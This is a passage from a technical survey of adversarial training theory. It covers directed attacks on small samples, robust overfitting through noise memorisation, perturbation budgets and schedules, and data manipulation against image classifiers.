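| 2,000 | 2.2 | below 0.01% | 9% |

The gap is widest at about 200 inputs. With fewer inputs, clean training also fails to learn the signal, so adversarial training lowers accuracy by less. Clarysse and colleagues observed the same rise and fall of the gap in their simulations.

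With enough inputs, near n = 2d by a classical counting argument, the noise alone can no longer separate the training set. Any weight on the noise then lowers the smallest margin, and both kinds of training converge to the signal coordinate, which has no robust error. In this model, adversarial training can at best match clean training. The theorem explains why adversarial training lowers robust accuracy on small samples, but not why it helps on large ones, as it does in the image experiments.

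### Other attacks on the same data

An ℓ∞ attack also perturbs the noise coordinates, which reverses the result. Clarysse and colleagues do not derive this case, but it can be estimated from the example with 1,000 coordinates. The clean-trained classifier has weight 6 on the signal and a noise vector of length 4.47 spread over the other 999 coordinates, so the absolute values of the classifier's weights sum to about 119. An ℓ∞ attack of size 0.6 can therefore reduce the margin by 0.6 × 119, or about 71. The mean margin is 36, so the classifier gets almost every attacked input wrong.

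During adversarial training, the same attack makes the noise useless for fitting the training set. In each noise coordinate, the average of noise value times label over the 50 inputs has a standard deviation of 0.14, and the largest of the 999 averages is only about 0.5. Each unit of weight on the noise thus adds at most about 0.5 to the average training margin, while the attack subtracts 0.6. The best classifier therefore puts no weight on the noise, and its robust error is zero.

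With an ℓ2 budget, adversarial training converges to the same direction as clean training, so in the limit it neither helps nor hurts. With an ℓ1 budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, adversarial training is harmful again. The worst ℓ1 perturbation changes only the coordinate with the largest weight. In the example, after training with budget 4, that coordinate is the signal, which has a weight of 2, while the largest noise weight is roughly 0.5. For this reason, the theorem extends to ℓ1 attacks, as Clarysse and colleagues prove.

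They also conjecture that other algorithms that fit the training set perfectly would be affected in the same way. One is AdaBoost, which maximises a margin measured with the ℓ1 norm of the weights and so favours sparse classifiers. That preference should suit data with a single signal coordinate, but they suspect the attack would push AdaBoost towards the wrong sparse solution.

### Experiments on small image sets

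For their main experiments, Clarysse and colleagues built their own version of Waterbirds. They pasted equal numbers of water birds and land birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds, so the background carries no information about the label. One attack adds the same constant, between −0.3 and 0.3, to every pixel of the bird, where pixel values range from 0 to 1. The other applies motion blur to the bird. The networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In the comparison across sample sizes, clean training gave a clean error below 10% even with the smallest samples.

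With 20 training images, robust error rose under both attacks as the training budget grew. Susceptibility fell slightly, but clean error rose by more. Under the brightness attack, adversarial training did worse than clean training with fewer than about 200 images and better with more. Under motion blur, it already helped with 50 images.

Early stopping did not remove the problem. With 20 images and the brightness attack, robust error was 33.5% after adversarial training and 29.1% after clean training, even though each run stopped at the point of lowest robust error on held-out images.

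The 2022 preprint by Clarysse and colleagues also reports results on CIFAR-10 with only 500 training images. The attack blacks out a 2-by-2-pixel square, and testing covers every position of the square. Each cell shows the result of clean training, then of adversarial training.

| Network | Clean error | Susceptibility | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 44% → 52% | 50% → 40% | 64% → 66% |
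| ResNet-50 | 45% → 53% | 47% → 45% | 62% → 68% |
| VGG-11 | 40% → 48% | 43% → 34% | 55% → 63% |
| VGG-16 | 41% → 50% | 48% → 42% | 60% → 65% |

They give no spread across runs for these figures, so the two-point difference for ResNet-34 means little by itself. However, all four networks moved in the same direction. In a related experiment with 500 images, they varied how many promising mask positions the training attack tried. A more thorough search lowered susceptibility but raised clean error by more, so robust error rose.

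An experiment with hand gestures comes closest to the linear theory. It trained logistic regression to distinguish two hand poses using 300 infrared images of ten people, with 40,000 pixels per image, and tested it on images of ten other people. Training with larger masks raised robust error. Displaying the weights as an image showed that adversarial training had moved weight from the hand to the background, much as the formula predicts.

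As a control, Clarysse and colleagues trained and tested on Waterbirds with ordinary ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations. Adversarial training again raised clean error, but it lowered robust error, even with few images. Under an ℓ∞ budget of only 2/255, clean-trained networks misclassified every test image. The harm therefore depends on the attack as well as the sample size, which is good evidence for the mechanism. The mechanism applies less widely in practice, since the experiments needed training sets of 20 to a few hundred images and attacks aimed at the object itself.

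Clarysse and colleagues suggest that, with few samples, one should avoid training on attacks that remove much class information, whatever attack one expects at test time, but they did not test this.

### When the effect should appear

The earlier paper *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) constructed a problem in which adversarial training on a finite sample lowers clean accuracy, even though the best classifier is both accurate and robust. The training problem is convex, so a failure of optimisation cannot explain the drop in accuracy. Adding unlabelled data mostly removed the loss. Clarysse and colleagues doubt that such remedies carry over to directed attacks, which target every relevant feature.

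Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) later made the dependence on the attack's direction more exact. Their paper, *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, derives formulas for clean and robust error when n and d both grow with a fixed ratio n/d. The inputs are Gaussian, and a hidden linear rule with some noise sets the labels. The attacker and the defender can each use larger perturbations in some directions than in others. Defending some directions lowers clean accuracy, while training can protect others without lowering it. If all features are of one type and data are plentiful, every form of adversarial training performs equally well. The model of Clarysse and colleagues is an extreme case, since its attack can change inputs only along the one direction that determines the label.

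*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) reports calculations for attacks that leave the true label unchanged. In these calculations, all the error measures of a robustly trained linear classifier fall steadily as n/d grows, under both attack norms considered.

More data helps less if the added inputs have too little signal. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) analyses a model in which some training inputs are "hard", meaning their signal strength is below the budget. As their number grows, the adversarially trained classifier loses both clean and robust accuracy on the other inputs. On new hard inputs, its clean accuracy rises but its robust accuracy still falls, because the attack reverses their signal. Lee and Chung prove that unlearnable training inputs can lead neural networks to memorise noise,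 with a robust test error of at least about one half.

### When every method needs more samples

In the model of Clarysse and colleagues, a better training method would solve the problem. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a problem that no training method can solve. Each input is yθ* plus normal noise of standard deviation σ, and θ* has length √d, so a typical coordinate has a signal strength of about 1. The signal is dense, and the attack has an ℓ∞ budget.

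They prove that if σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4), a single training input is enough for a clean error of 1%. The classifier uses the input multiplied by its label, yx, as its weight vector. These weights are mostly noise, but the noise is spread over so many coordinates that it largely cancels when the classifier scores a new input.

The noise in the learned weights does not cancel in the sum of their absolute values, which determines how much an ℓ∞ attack can reduce the margin. Suppose that every coordinate of θ* is 1 or −1, with d = 10,000 and σ = 5. The mean margin is about 10,000 with a standard deviation of 2,550, so the clean error is about 0.004%. The absolute weights sum to about 40,700, so an attack with a budget of 0.25 reduces the margin by 10,200 and causes about half of all inputs to be misclassified. Under the same attack, the true vector θ* would lose a quarter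 of its margin and make almost no errors.

Averaging n labelled inputs divides the noise in each weight by √n. In the example, averaging four inputs reduces the robust error to about 0.03%. With d = 10⁸ and σ = 50, one input gives almost perfect clean accuracy, but robustness at the same budget requires about 120 inputs. In general, averaging gives a robust classifier once n is of order ε²√d, for budgets ε between about d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4.

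Schmidt and colleagues also prove that no learning algorithm, linear or not, can do much better. If θ* is drawn at random and n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, the expected robust error is at least about one half. With so few samples, the data reveal little about each coordinate of θ*, and the best estimate of every coordinate is smaller than ε. The adversary can therefore subtract this estimate from the class mean. Given the training data, the remaining signal is equally likely to point either way, so the learner can only guess. The adversary needs only one perturbation per class and can choose it without knowing the trained classifier.

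Clarysse and colleagues point out that Schmidt and colleagues compare how many samples are needed for low clean error and for low robust error, whereas their own theorem compares two training methods on robust error alone.

The number of extra samples needed for robustness depends on the data as well as the dimension. In a second model, Schmidt and colleagues make every coordinate 1 or −1, agreeing with the example's class slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need many more samples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of 1 and −1 undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so it needs no more samples than clean learning. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and adding such a threshold to a network trained on them greatly reduced the number of training images it needed for robustness.

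CIFAR-10 has no such shortcut. Schmidt and colleagues observed robust overfitting in the network they trained on it, and they suggest that the data set may be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly.

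## Networks that fit the noise instead of the signal

In the linear model with few samples, adversarial training lowers robust accuracy by moving weight from the signal to the noise. A network can also memorize each training input's label from that input's own noise. Li and Li (2025) prove that a small convolutional network does this when the attack removes almost all of the signal, and that this causes robust overfitting.

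Rice, Wong and Kolter drew attention to this failure in 2020 with experiments on several image datasets. Wang, Zhang and Arora recount in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2024) that the robust test loss rose after the first cut in the learning rate, while the robust training loss kept falling. Rice and colleagues tried to fix this with early stopping, regularisation and other learning-rate schedules.

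### Memorising takes few parameters

Li and Li first ask how large a network must be to combine high clean accuracy with robust overfitting. They assume that the inputs are bounded, that the two classes lie more than 2ε apart, and that some network of moderate size classifies clean inputs well but is not robust. For N training inputs of D numbers each, adding about ND parameters, up to logarithmic factors, is enough to fit the perturbed training set as well. The larger network matches the original except within distance ε of a training input, where it outputs that input's label. Each of the N exceptions requires computing one distance, which takes about D parameters.

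Robustness on new inputs can require a much larger network. For some data that meet the same conditions, every ReLU network has a robust test error bounded away from zero unless its size is exponential in D. This is a worst case, and neither result shows which network the training algorithm will find.

Experiments on images fit the memorisation account reasonably well. On CIFAR-10, making a 34-layer residual network ten times wider raised its robust training accuracy from 64% to 99.6%, while very small networks on MNIST predicted only one class. Li and Li also measured how steeply the loss changes around images. Around training images, the loss became flatter for perturbations within the training budget and stayed steep beyond it, as in the construction. Any robust network would also have a flat loss within the budget, but around CIFAR-10 test images the loss within the budget became steeper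 as training went on.

### A budget just below the signal strength

Li and Li use a patch model to study training itself. One patch of each input equals αy·w*, where w* is a fixed unit vector. The other patches hold Gaussian noise orthogonal to w*, with standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates, so a noise patch has length about σ√d. The signal strength α exceeds this length by a factor that grows as a power of d.

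The network applies its filters wᵣ to every patch, raises each response to an odd power q, and adds the results. Up to a constant factor, its output is

f(X) = Σᵣ Σⱼ (wᵣ · xⱼ)^q

The proof uses q = 3. As in Li and Li's 2024 model, a filter learns slowly from a patch it barely matches and faster as the match improves.

The training attack can change only the signal patch, and only along w*. At its worst it shrinks the signal from α to α − ε. The margin y·f(X) is therefore

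clean input: α^q · U + V

perturbed input: (α − ε)^q · U + V

where U = Σᵣ (wᵣ · w*)^q measures how much of the signal the network has learned, and V is the contribution of the input's own noise patches.

The budget is ε = α(1 − 1/√d), up to logarithmic factors in the 1/√d term. For d = 10,000, the remaining signal is at most about 1% of α, and cubing reduces its contribution to the margin to a millionth of the clean value. The network therefore has to use the noise to classify a perturbed training input with any confidence.

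The training loss is a weighted average, with weight λ on the perturbed inputs and 1 − λ on the clean ones. The theorem requires λ to be below 1, so it does not cover training on perturbed inputs alone.

### The three phases of training

Write u for the largest overlap of any filter with w*, and v for the largest overlap with a given noise patch of one training input, counted as positive if it favours that input's label. Ignoring constants, the lemmas of Li and Li amount to two growth rules for q = 3:

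u ← u + η · α³ · u² · s_clean

v ← v + η · (σ²d/N) · v² · s_pert

Here η is the learning rate, and s_clean and s_pert are the probabilities that the network still assigns to the wrong class on clean and on perturbed training inputs. The second rule has a factor of 1/N because each noise patch occurs in only one of the N inputs.

At first, the clean inputs make the signal grow. After about 1/(ησ₀α³) steps, where σ₀ is the size of the initial weights, u reaches order 1/α. The term α³U is then of order 1, and the network classifies clean inputs correctly.

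The network now almost stops learning the signal. The clean inputs have a low loss, so they produce only small updates. The perturbed inputs still have a high loss, but their signal patch is much weaker, which multiplies its effect on u by ((α − ε)/α)³, about a millionth in the example.

The attack does not change the noise patches, so v keeps growing as long as the loss on the perturbed inputs stays high. After about N/(ησ₀(σ√d)³) steps, V reaches order 1 for every training input. The network then also classifies the perturbed training inputs correctly, and the loss tends to zero.

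### Why the network fails on new perturbed inputs

On a new clean input, the signal contributes about 1 to the margin. The new noise has almost no overlap with the memorised noise, so V is small and the prediction is correct. On a new perturbed input, the signal contributes only about a millionth, so even a small V outweighs it. Since V is as likely to be negative as positive, the network is right about half the time. Li and Li prove that clean test error and robust training error both tend to zero as d grows, while robust test error is at least one half in the limit.

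A network with a single filter along w* would have V = 0 and classify all of these perturbed inputs correctly, so the failure is avoidable as long as the attack changes only the signal patch.

An unrestricted ℓ2 attack changes this, as a short calculation not in their paper shows. The attacker can halve the signal of a positive input and replace one noise patch with −(α/2)w*. This perturbation has length √(α²/2 + σ²d), or about 0.71α when the noise is much shorter than the signal. The attacker can turn a negative input into the same two patches in the opposite order. The network treats all patches alike, so it produces the same output for both inputs, and no choice of weights gives a robust accuracy above one half. The theorem is informative because its proof uses the restricted attack, against which better weights exist.

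The high clean accuracy in the theorem depends on the clean part of the loss. With λ = 1, the signal would grow from the start at a rate proportional to (α − ε)³ instead of α³, which is a million times slower in the example. The network could then fit the noise first, in which case it would also classify new clean inputs poorly.

Li and Li also allow N to grow as any power of d. But when there are many inputs, the noise patches overlap, and updates from other inputs can outweigh those from a patch's own input. Lee and Chung, who use a very similar model, require d to be at least of order N².

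### What the simulation shows

Li and Li ran a simulation with 20 training inputs, each with one signal patch and one noise patch of 100 numbers. They set α = 10, σ = 1, q = 3 and λ = 0.9, so signal and noise patches had about the same length. The signal grew first and the noise later, as the theory predicts.

| | Training inputs | Test inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 100% | 98.5% |
| Robust accuracy | 100% | 17.5% |

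The budget in this simulation was also 10, although the theorem requires it to be below α. With ε = α, the attacker can erase the signal completely. Two inputs with the same noise and opposite labels then become identical, and any classifier gets at least one of them wrong. No classifier can therefore exceed 50% robust accuracy on these data, and one that always gives the same answer reaches it. (A standard attack can also write the other class's signal into the noise patch, which may explain why the network scored below 50%.)

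The simulation is reasonable evidence for the order of the phases and for memorisation of the training set. But the 17.5% figure shows little about avoidable failure. A better test would keep the budget clearly below α and vary the number of training inputs.

### Where the signal gives way to noise

The growth rules suggest roughly what such a test would find. The following estimate is a heuristic and does not come from any of the papers. Suppose that training uses only perturbed inputs, so the signal grows at a rate set by α − ε. It then takes about 1/(ησ₀(α − ε)³) steps to learn the signal and N/(ησ₀(σ√d)³) steps to memorise the noise. The ratio of the second time to the first, for a general power q, is

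N · ( (α − ε) / (σ√d) )^q

If this is well above 1, the network learns the signal first, which lowers the loss on perturbed inputs and leaves little to drive memorisation. If it is well below 1, the network fits the noise first.

With the simulation's values of α = 10, σ√d = 10 and q = 3, the ratio equals 1 at ε = 6.3 for 20 training inputs and at ε = 9.2 for 2,000. The table gives the number of inputs at which the change occurs for several budgets.

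| ε | Remaining signal | Training inputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 8 | 2 | 125 |
| 9 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 9.5 | 0.5 | 8,000 |
| 10 | 0 | no number is enough |

Two existing results support parts of this estimate. At ε = 0 it reduces to N(α/(σ√d))^q, the quantity in the condition for clean training to learn the signal first. Lee and Chung assume that α is at least σ√d/N^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors, which for q = 3 means this quantity is at least 1. But their condition contains α rather than α − ε, so it does not confirm how the change depends on the budget.

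A linear model also fits the noise when it has few samples. Its weights on signal and noise are equal when N((α − ε)/(σ√d))² = 1, where N is the number of training inputs, α − ε is the signal that remains after the attack, and σ√d is the length of the noise. The network's condition has an exponent of 3 instead of 2, so the network needs more data when the remaining signal is weak. If that signal is a tenth of the length of the noise, the linear model switches from fitting mainly noise to fitting mainly signal at 100 inputs, and the network switches at 1,000.

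The heuristic ignores constants and logarithms, and it assumes that noise patches hardly overlap. The figure for 2,000 inputs is less reliable because 2,000 noise vectors in 100 dimensions overlap heavily. Giving some weight to clean inputs, as Li and Li do, would help the network learn the signal, and the change would happen at a larger budget.

### When fitting noise does little harm

Other theorems show that adversarially trained networks can fit noise and still be robust. Overfitting is called benign when a model fits noisy training data perfectly but predicts new data nearly as well as any model could. Wang and colleagues prove that overfitting can be benign in adversarially trained two-layer networks when inputs have the form yμ + noise and a small share of the training labels may be wrong. They train against the exact worst ℓ2 perturbation of the whole input. Their theorem requires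 the dimension d to be at least of order n² and n‖μ‖², where n is the number of training inputs and ‖μ‖ is the signal strength.

Under these conditions the robust training loss tends to zero, even though some labels are wrong, and clean test error comes close to the share of wrong labels. Robust test error also comes close to that share, but only if the perturbation budget is small enough. The training loss result holds for budgets up to ‖μ‖, partly because the first training step uses unperturbed inputs. If that step used perturbed inputs, the budget would have to stay below a fixed fraction of ‖μ‖.

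Wang and colleagues extend the work of Chen and colleagues on linear classifiers. They also argue that the earlier paper does not show that the trained classifier has a small robust training error, so its claim of benign overfitting is questionable.

In a linear example with ‖μ‖ = 14, σ = 1, d = 10,000, n = 50 and correct labels, the same fit can be benign at one budget and harmful at another. Under an ℓ2 budget, adversarial training converges to the same classifier as clean training. With its weights scaled to length 1, this classifier has a margin of about 19.9 on every training input. On new inputs, the margin averages 9.85, with a standard deviation of 1.

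| ε | Robust training error | Robust test error | Robust test error, signal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 0.2% | below 0.001% |
| 9.85 | 0% | 50% | below 0.01% |
| 12 | 0% | 98.4% | 2.3% |

The last column shows a classifier that uses only the direction of μ. At ε = 12, the trained classifier is robust on every training input but on almost no new ones, even though ε is still below ‖μ‖ and a good robust classifier exists. At ε = 7, the noise in its weights does little harm.

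*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* reaches a similar result on data much like those of Li and Li, with one signal patch and noise in the others. The budget applies to each patch separately. The paper's bound on robust test error can be rewritten as

robust test error ≤ exp( −C · (‖μ‖ − ε)² / σ² )

for some constant C, so it depends on the remaining signal. The theorem also requires N‖μ‖²/(σ²d) to be at least a constant, which is the ratio from the heuristic with q = 2 and ε = 0.

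The budget also determines whether the transformer can use its attention mechanism, which sets how much weight each patch gets. For budgets up to about ‖μ‖ divided by a logarithmic factor, training proceeds almost as it does on clean inputs. With larger budgets, the attack cancels the updates to the attention weights, which stay nearly uniform, and the transformer behaves like a linear model. It can still overfit benignly, but it needs more data or a stronger signal.

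The theorem caps the attacker's budget at an unspecified constant times ‖μ‖. That constant must be below 0.71 because the signal vectors of the two classes are orthogonal, so an attacker with a budget of ‖μ‖/√2, or about 0.71‖μ‖, can move both to their midpoint.

The benign results do not conflict with Li and Li's theorem, because they leave a substantial part of the signal after the attack, while in the theorem the remaining signal is a vanishing fraction of α.

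### Training inputs the network cannot learn robustly

Robust overfitting occurs at ordinary budgets, where most images should keep some signal. Lee and Chung propose that the cause is a minority of training images whose robust features a given network cannot represent. For each of four network types, they trained 60 models on CIFAR-10, using six training methods with ten random seeds each, and evaluated each model at its peak robust accuracy. The table shows how many of the 50,000 training images all 60 models of a given type agreed on.

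| Network | Misclassified by all 60 | Correctly classified by all 60 |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8,979 | 19,385 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 21,899 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1,697 | 19,610 |
| WRN-34-10 | 1,559 | 16,397 |

The two WRN models (wide residual networks) are much larger than the others. The share of training images that are "unlearnable" falls from 18% for the smallest network to 3% for the largest. Lee and Chung conclude that most of these images are not corrupt, since larger networks can learn them. This is plausible, but larger networks also memorise more easily, and some may have memorised these images before reaching peak robust accuracy. The number of images that all models classify correctly does not rise with size in the same way.

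Their theory adds a second signal vector to Li and Li's patch model. Most training inputs contain αy·u in their signal patch, while a few contain αy·v instead. The network's weights stay orthogonal to v throughout training, so the network cannot detect v, and the inputs that contain it are effectively pure noise. Test inputs contain only u as their signal vector, and the perturbation budget is too small to remove all of that signal.

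Lee and Chung prove that adversarial training has two possible outcomes:

- If every training input contains u, the network learns u, its response to noise stays at the initial level, and its robust test error tends to zero.
- If a few inputs contain v, the network still learns u but also memorises the noise of at least one of those inputs. Its robust test error is then at least one half in the limit.

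The number of inputs with v can be as small as a constant and is at most of order log d, however large the training set is. After the network has learned u, the other inputs have a low loss and hardly affect the weights. The inputs with v keep a high loss, which the network can reduce only by fitting their noise.

Memorising one input harms predictions on all the others because the memorised pattern gives the attacker a new direction in which to perturb them. The theorem assumes an ℓ∞ budget larger than σ, the typical size of the noise in a coordinate. The attacker can therefore write the pattern into a noise patch of any new input, with the sign that favours the wrong class, and outweigh the signal.

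This account also fits the rise and fall of robust test accuracy during training. The network learns u after about 1/(ησ₀α³) steps and memorises noise only after about N/(ησ₀(σ√d)³) steps, the same times as in Li and Li's model. If training stopped between these times, the network would be robust, which may be why early stopping helps.

### Confident teachers make it worse

Lee and Chung developed this theory to explain adversarial distillation, in which a student network learns to match the output probabilities of a robust teacher network on perturbed inputs. A more robust teacher sometimes produces a less robust student. In their model, both kinds of teacher are confident on inputs with u, but they differ on inputs with v.

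A teacher that cannot detect v gives each class a probability of one half on those inputs. The student's output there starts near zero, which already corresponds to one half, so the loss does not steadily push it to fit the noise. The student's robust test error tends to zero, even if training continues past the point where ordinary adversarial training memorises noise. If the teacher can detect v, its probabilities are almost the same as the labels, so the student memorises noise as it would in ordinary adversarial training, and its robust test error is again at least one half in the limit.

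To test this on images, Lee and Chung trained ResNet-18 on subsets of CIFAR-10 in which they replaced up to 20% of the learnable images with unlearnable ones. As the share of unlearnable images rose, robust test accuracy fell under ordinary adversarial training and with a confident teacher, but it remained stable with an uncertain teacher. Robust training accuracy with the uncertain teacher also stayed below 100%, which suggests that the student did not fit some of the images.

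They also compared two teachers across five distillation methods. When the teacher was confident on unlearnable images, the students' final robust accuracy averaged 40.7% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, and their robust accuracy had fallen an average of 7.2 percentage points from its peak. When the teacher was uncertain on those images, the students averaged 50.6%, and the drop was 0.5 points. This comparison does not isolate the effect of confidence, because the teachers also differ in architecture and training. But across a wider collection of public robust models, teachers that were less certain on unlearnable images also tended to produce more robust students. The teachers' own robust accuracy correlated negatively with that of their students.

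## How large the budget may be

The theorems on selection, purification and noise memorisation differ in how much of the signal the budget lets the adversary remove. The table lists each theorem's conditions and result.

| Source | Data and attack | Strong signal | Weak features or noise | Training budget ε | Training inputs | Result of adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | One strong coordinate, many weak; ℓ∞ | 1, correct with probability p | Weak features of strength η | 2η to just below 1 | Unlimited | Keeps only the strong coordinate; robust accuracy p |
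| Li and Li, 2024 | Strong and weak patches; ℓ∞ | α | Weak features of strength β, far below α | At least about β, far below α | Polynomial in d | Learns the strong feature; robust error tends to 0 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Sparse coding; ℓ2 | At least 1/√k per active vector | About 1/√d along the dense direction | k^(−(0.5 + 10c)) to k^(−(0.5 + c)) | Polynomial in d | Removes dense mixtures; robust error tends to 0 |
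| Wang, Zhang and Arora | Signal plus noise; ℓ2 | ‖μ‖ | Noise longer than the signal | Small compared with ‖μ‖ | At most about √d | Fits noise, but stays robust |
| Schmidt and colleagues | Dense signal; ℓ∞ | About 1 per coordinate | Noise up to about d^(1/4) per coordinate | Up to 1/4 | Below about ε²√d / log d | Robust error at least about 1/2 for any method |
| Clarysse and colleagues | One signal coordinate; attack on the signal only | s | Noise σ per coordinate | Any below s | Fewer than coordinates | Robust error rises with ε |
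| Li and Li, 2025 | One signal patch; attack on the signal only | α | Noise of length σ√d, below α | About α(1 − 1/√d) | Polynomial in d | Memorises noise; robust error at least about 1/2 |
| Lee and Chung | One signal patch, undetectable in a few inputs; ℓ∞ | α | Noise σ per coordinate | Above σ, too small to erase the signal | At most about √d | Memorises noise; robust error at least about 1/2 |

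### Which results are compatible

The selection theorem of Li and Li (2024) requires a budget far below α, while the noise theorem of Li and Li (2025) uses one just below α, so the two do not contradict each other. Neither covers a budget of half the signal. At that budget, the growth-rate estimate for the noise model suggests that the outcome depends on the number of training inputs.

The result of Clarysse and colleagues comes from the small sample and the directed attack. It holds even at budgets far below the signal strength, so the ratio of budget to signal does not explain it.

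It also does not explain the result of Lee and Chung, whose network cannot use the signal in a few training inputs at any budget. This suggests comparing the budget with the signal in each input rather than with the average signal, which can hide these few inputs.

The selection and purification accounts both put the budget above the fragile component and below the strong one, at least in the limit of large d. In Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem, the gap between the largest budget and the strong component widens very slowly as d grows. With k = 27 and c = 0.01, the largest budget is still 97% of the smallest active coefficient. The two accounts still differ on what clean training has learned before any attack. In the selection account the strong features have barely grown, while in the purification account most of them are already present. Both accounts can be true of different artificial data,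 but they lead to different predictions about how much a given image network must change to become robust.

### At and above the signal strength

In the example with 10,004 coordinates, the shrinkage rule sets every weight to zero once ε reaches 1.5, the mean of the strong coordinates. The best linear classifier then gives the same answer for every input.

*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) states a similar result for linear classifiers with any number of classes K. With all weights at zero, the loss is log K whatever the input or the perturbation. The paper claims that, for a large enough budget, no other weights give a lower loss. Its proof gives a threshold that depends on the weights and, with three or more classes, grows without limit as the weights shrink, so it does not establish a single budget that works for all weights. A simpler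 argument shows that any ε at least as large as the norm of every training input works for all weights. The adversary can then move each input to the origin, where every linear classifier without a bias term has a loss of log K.

For two classes and the logistic loss, one can find the exact threshold. Let m be the average of yx over the training set. For small weights w and an ℓ∞ budget, the average adversarial loss is about

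log 2 − ½( w·m − ε‖w‖₁ )

This is below log 2 for some w only if ε is smaller than the largest absolute value among the coordinates of m. Since the loss is convex, larger weights cannot lower it if no small step away from zero does. With unlimited data, m equals μ, so the threshold in the example is 1.5, as in the shrinkage rule. Under an ℓ2 budget, the threshold is the length of μ, which is 5.83.

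Liu and colleagues illustrate the shape of the loss with one input, x = 1, and one weight θ. The clean loss is log(1 + exp(θ)), so training should make θ negative. Under attack it becomes

log( 1 + exp(θ + ε|θ|) )

At θ = 0, the slope of the loss is (1 − ε)/2 on the left and (1 + ε)/2 on the right. For ε = 0.6, these are 0.2 and 0.8, so gradient descent still moves θ to the left. For ε = 1.2, they are −0.1 and 1.1, so the loss rises in both directions and θ = 0 is the best choice.

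The jump in slope equals ε. In deep networks, the gradient can also change abruptly when a small shift in the weights makes a different perturbation the worst one. Liu and colleagues prove that the possible size of this change in the gradient grows with the budget. On CIFAR-10, they found that gradients were almost zero at the end of clean training but stayed large at the end of adversarial training, and were larger for larger budgets.

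### Training that stalls although a robust solution exists

The theorem on constant classifiers does not apply to deep networks, whose loss is not convex. But most networks start with small weights, so their output is nearly constant, and a large budget can keep it that way. Liu and colleagues tracked the first 2,000 updates of networks trained on CIFAR-10. With larger budgets, the gradients were smaller, the weights moved less and robust training error fell more slowly.

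One possible reason comes from the patch models. With a cubic activation and an attack at full strength from the start, the strong feature initially grows at a rate proportional to (α − ε)³. A budget of 0.9α leaves a tenth of the signal but makes this initial growth a thousand times slower than without an attack.

ReLU networks can also stop learning altogether. When a ReLU neuron's input is well below zero, a small perturbation leaves its output at zero, so adversarial training favours such "dead" neurons. If every neuron in a layer is dead on all training inputs, no gradient reaches the earlier layers, and the later layers receive the same values for every input. Liu and colleagues report that this usually happens in narrow networks with large budgets.

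Li and Li adversarially trained five sizes of LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. At the three smallest sizes, the network always predicted the same digit, and its robust training accuracy was 11.7%. At the two largest sizes, robust training accuracy was above 99%. Clean training gave accurate classifiers even at the small sizes. Li and Li connect these results to their theorems on how many parameters robustness requires.

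However, the largest network that failed had convolutional layers of 8 and 16 filters and a hidden layer of 256 units. Liu and colleagues trained a LeNet with the same layer sizes at a larger budget of 0.4. It failed to converge when the budget was constant but performed competitively when the budget rose gradually from zero, and so did a network half as wide. The failure at that size was therefore probably caused by optimisation rather than a lack of capacity. But the smallest LeNet of Li and Li, with one filter in its first convolutional layer and two in its second, may be too small.

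### Raising the budget gradually

In the linear schedule of Liu and colleagues, the budget rises steadily from zero to its target halfway through training and then stays there. A second schedule follows a cosine curve. The next table compares a constant budget with the linear schedule. The robust errors are against AutoPGD with the cross-entropy loss. AutoPGD is a version of projected gradient descent that adapts its step size.

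| Network and data | Target ε | Clean error, constant → linear | Robust error, constant → linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.4 | 1.6% → 1.1% | 15.2% → 13.9% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 28.3% → 23.6% | 58.2% → 57.7% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 18.6% → 18.6% | 57.3% → 55.7% |

The gains in robustness are modest, and only the gain for ResNet-18 is clearly larger than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points for LeNet. The stronger evidence for schedules is that they allow small networks to train that otherwise fail, and on MNIST they work over a wider range of learning rates. Gradually raising the learning rate did not have the same effect.

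Liu and colleagues also restarted the schedule twice during training and combined the three resulting networks. For ResNet-18 this lowered robust error to about 50%. Restarting only the learning rate, with a constant budget, did almost as well, so most of the gain came from combining networks.

In the selection theorem of Li and Li (2024), adversarial training automatically starts gradually, because the attack hardly changes the inputs while the weights are small.

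A schedule might also delay noise memorisation. Suppose the budget rises slowly enough that the network always classifies the perturbed training inputs correctly by their signal. The network's overlap with the signal is then about 1/(α − ε), much larger than at the start of training. By the growth rules for the noise model, this overlap grows at a relative rate proportional to (α − ε)², and the overlap with the noise at a rate proportional to σ₀(σ√d)³/N. With the values from Li and Li's simulation, the two rates are equal when the remaining signal, α − ε, is about 0.7. This gives a budget of about 9.3, compared with the estimate of 6.3 for a constant budget. Both estimates ignore constant factors, but the difference is large enough to test in the same simulation.

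### When someone has altered the training data

So far the training inputs have had the same signal strengths as the test inputs. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) consider an attacker who wants adversarial training to produce a fragile network. Before training begins, the attacker changes each coordinate of the training inputs by at most ε and leaves the labels correct.

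In the paper's Gaussian model, the attacker does the most harm by making the training data easier to classify, shifting every coordinate of each example by ε towards the example's class. Adversarial training with budget ε subtracts the same amount, which restores the original means and so produces the same classifier as standard training on clean data.

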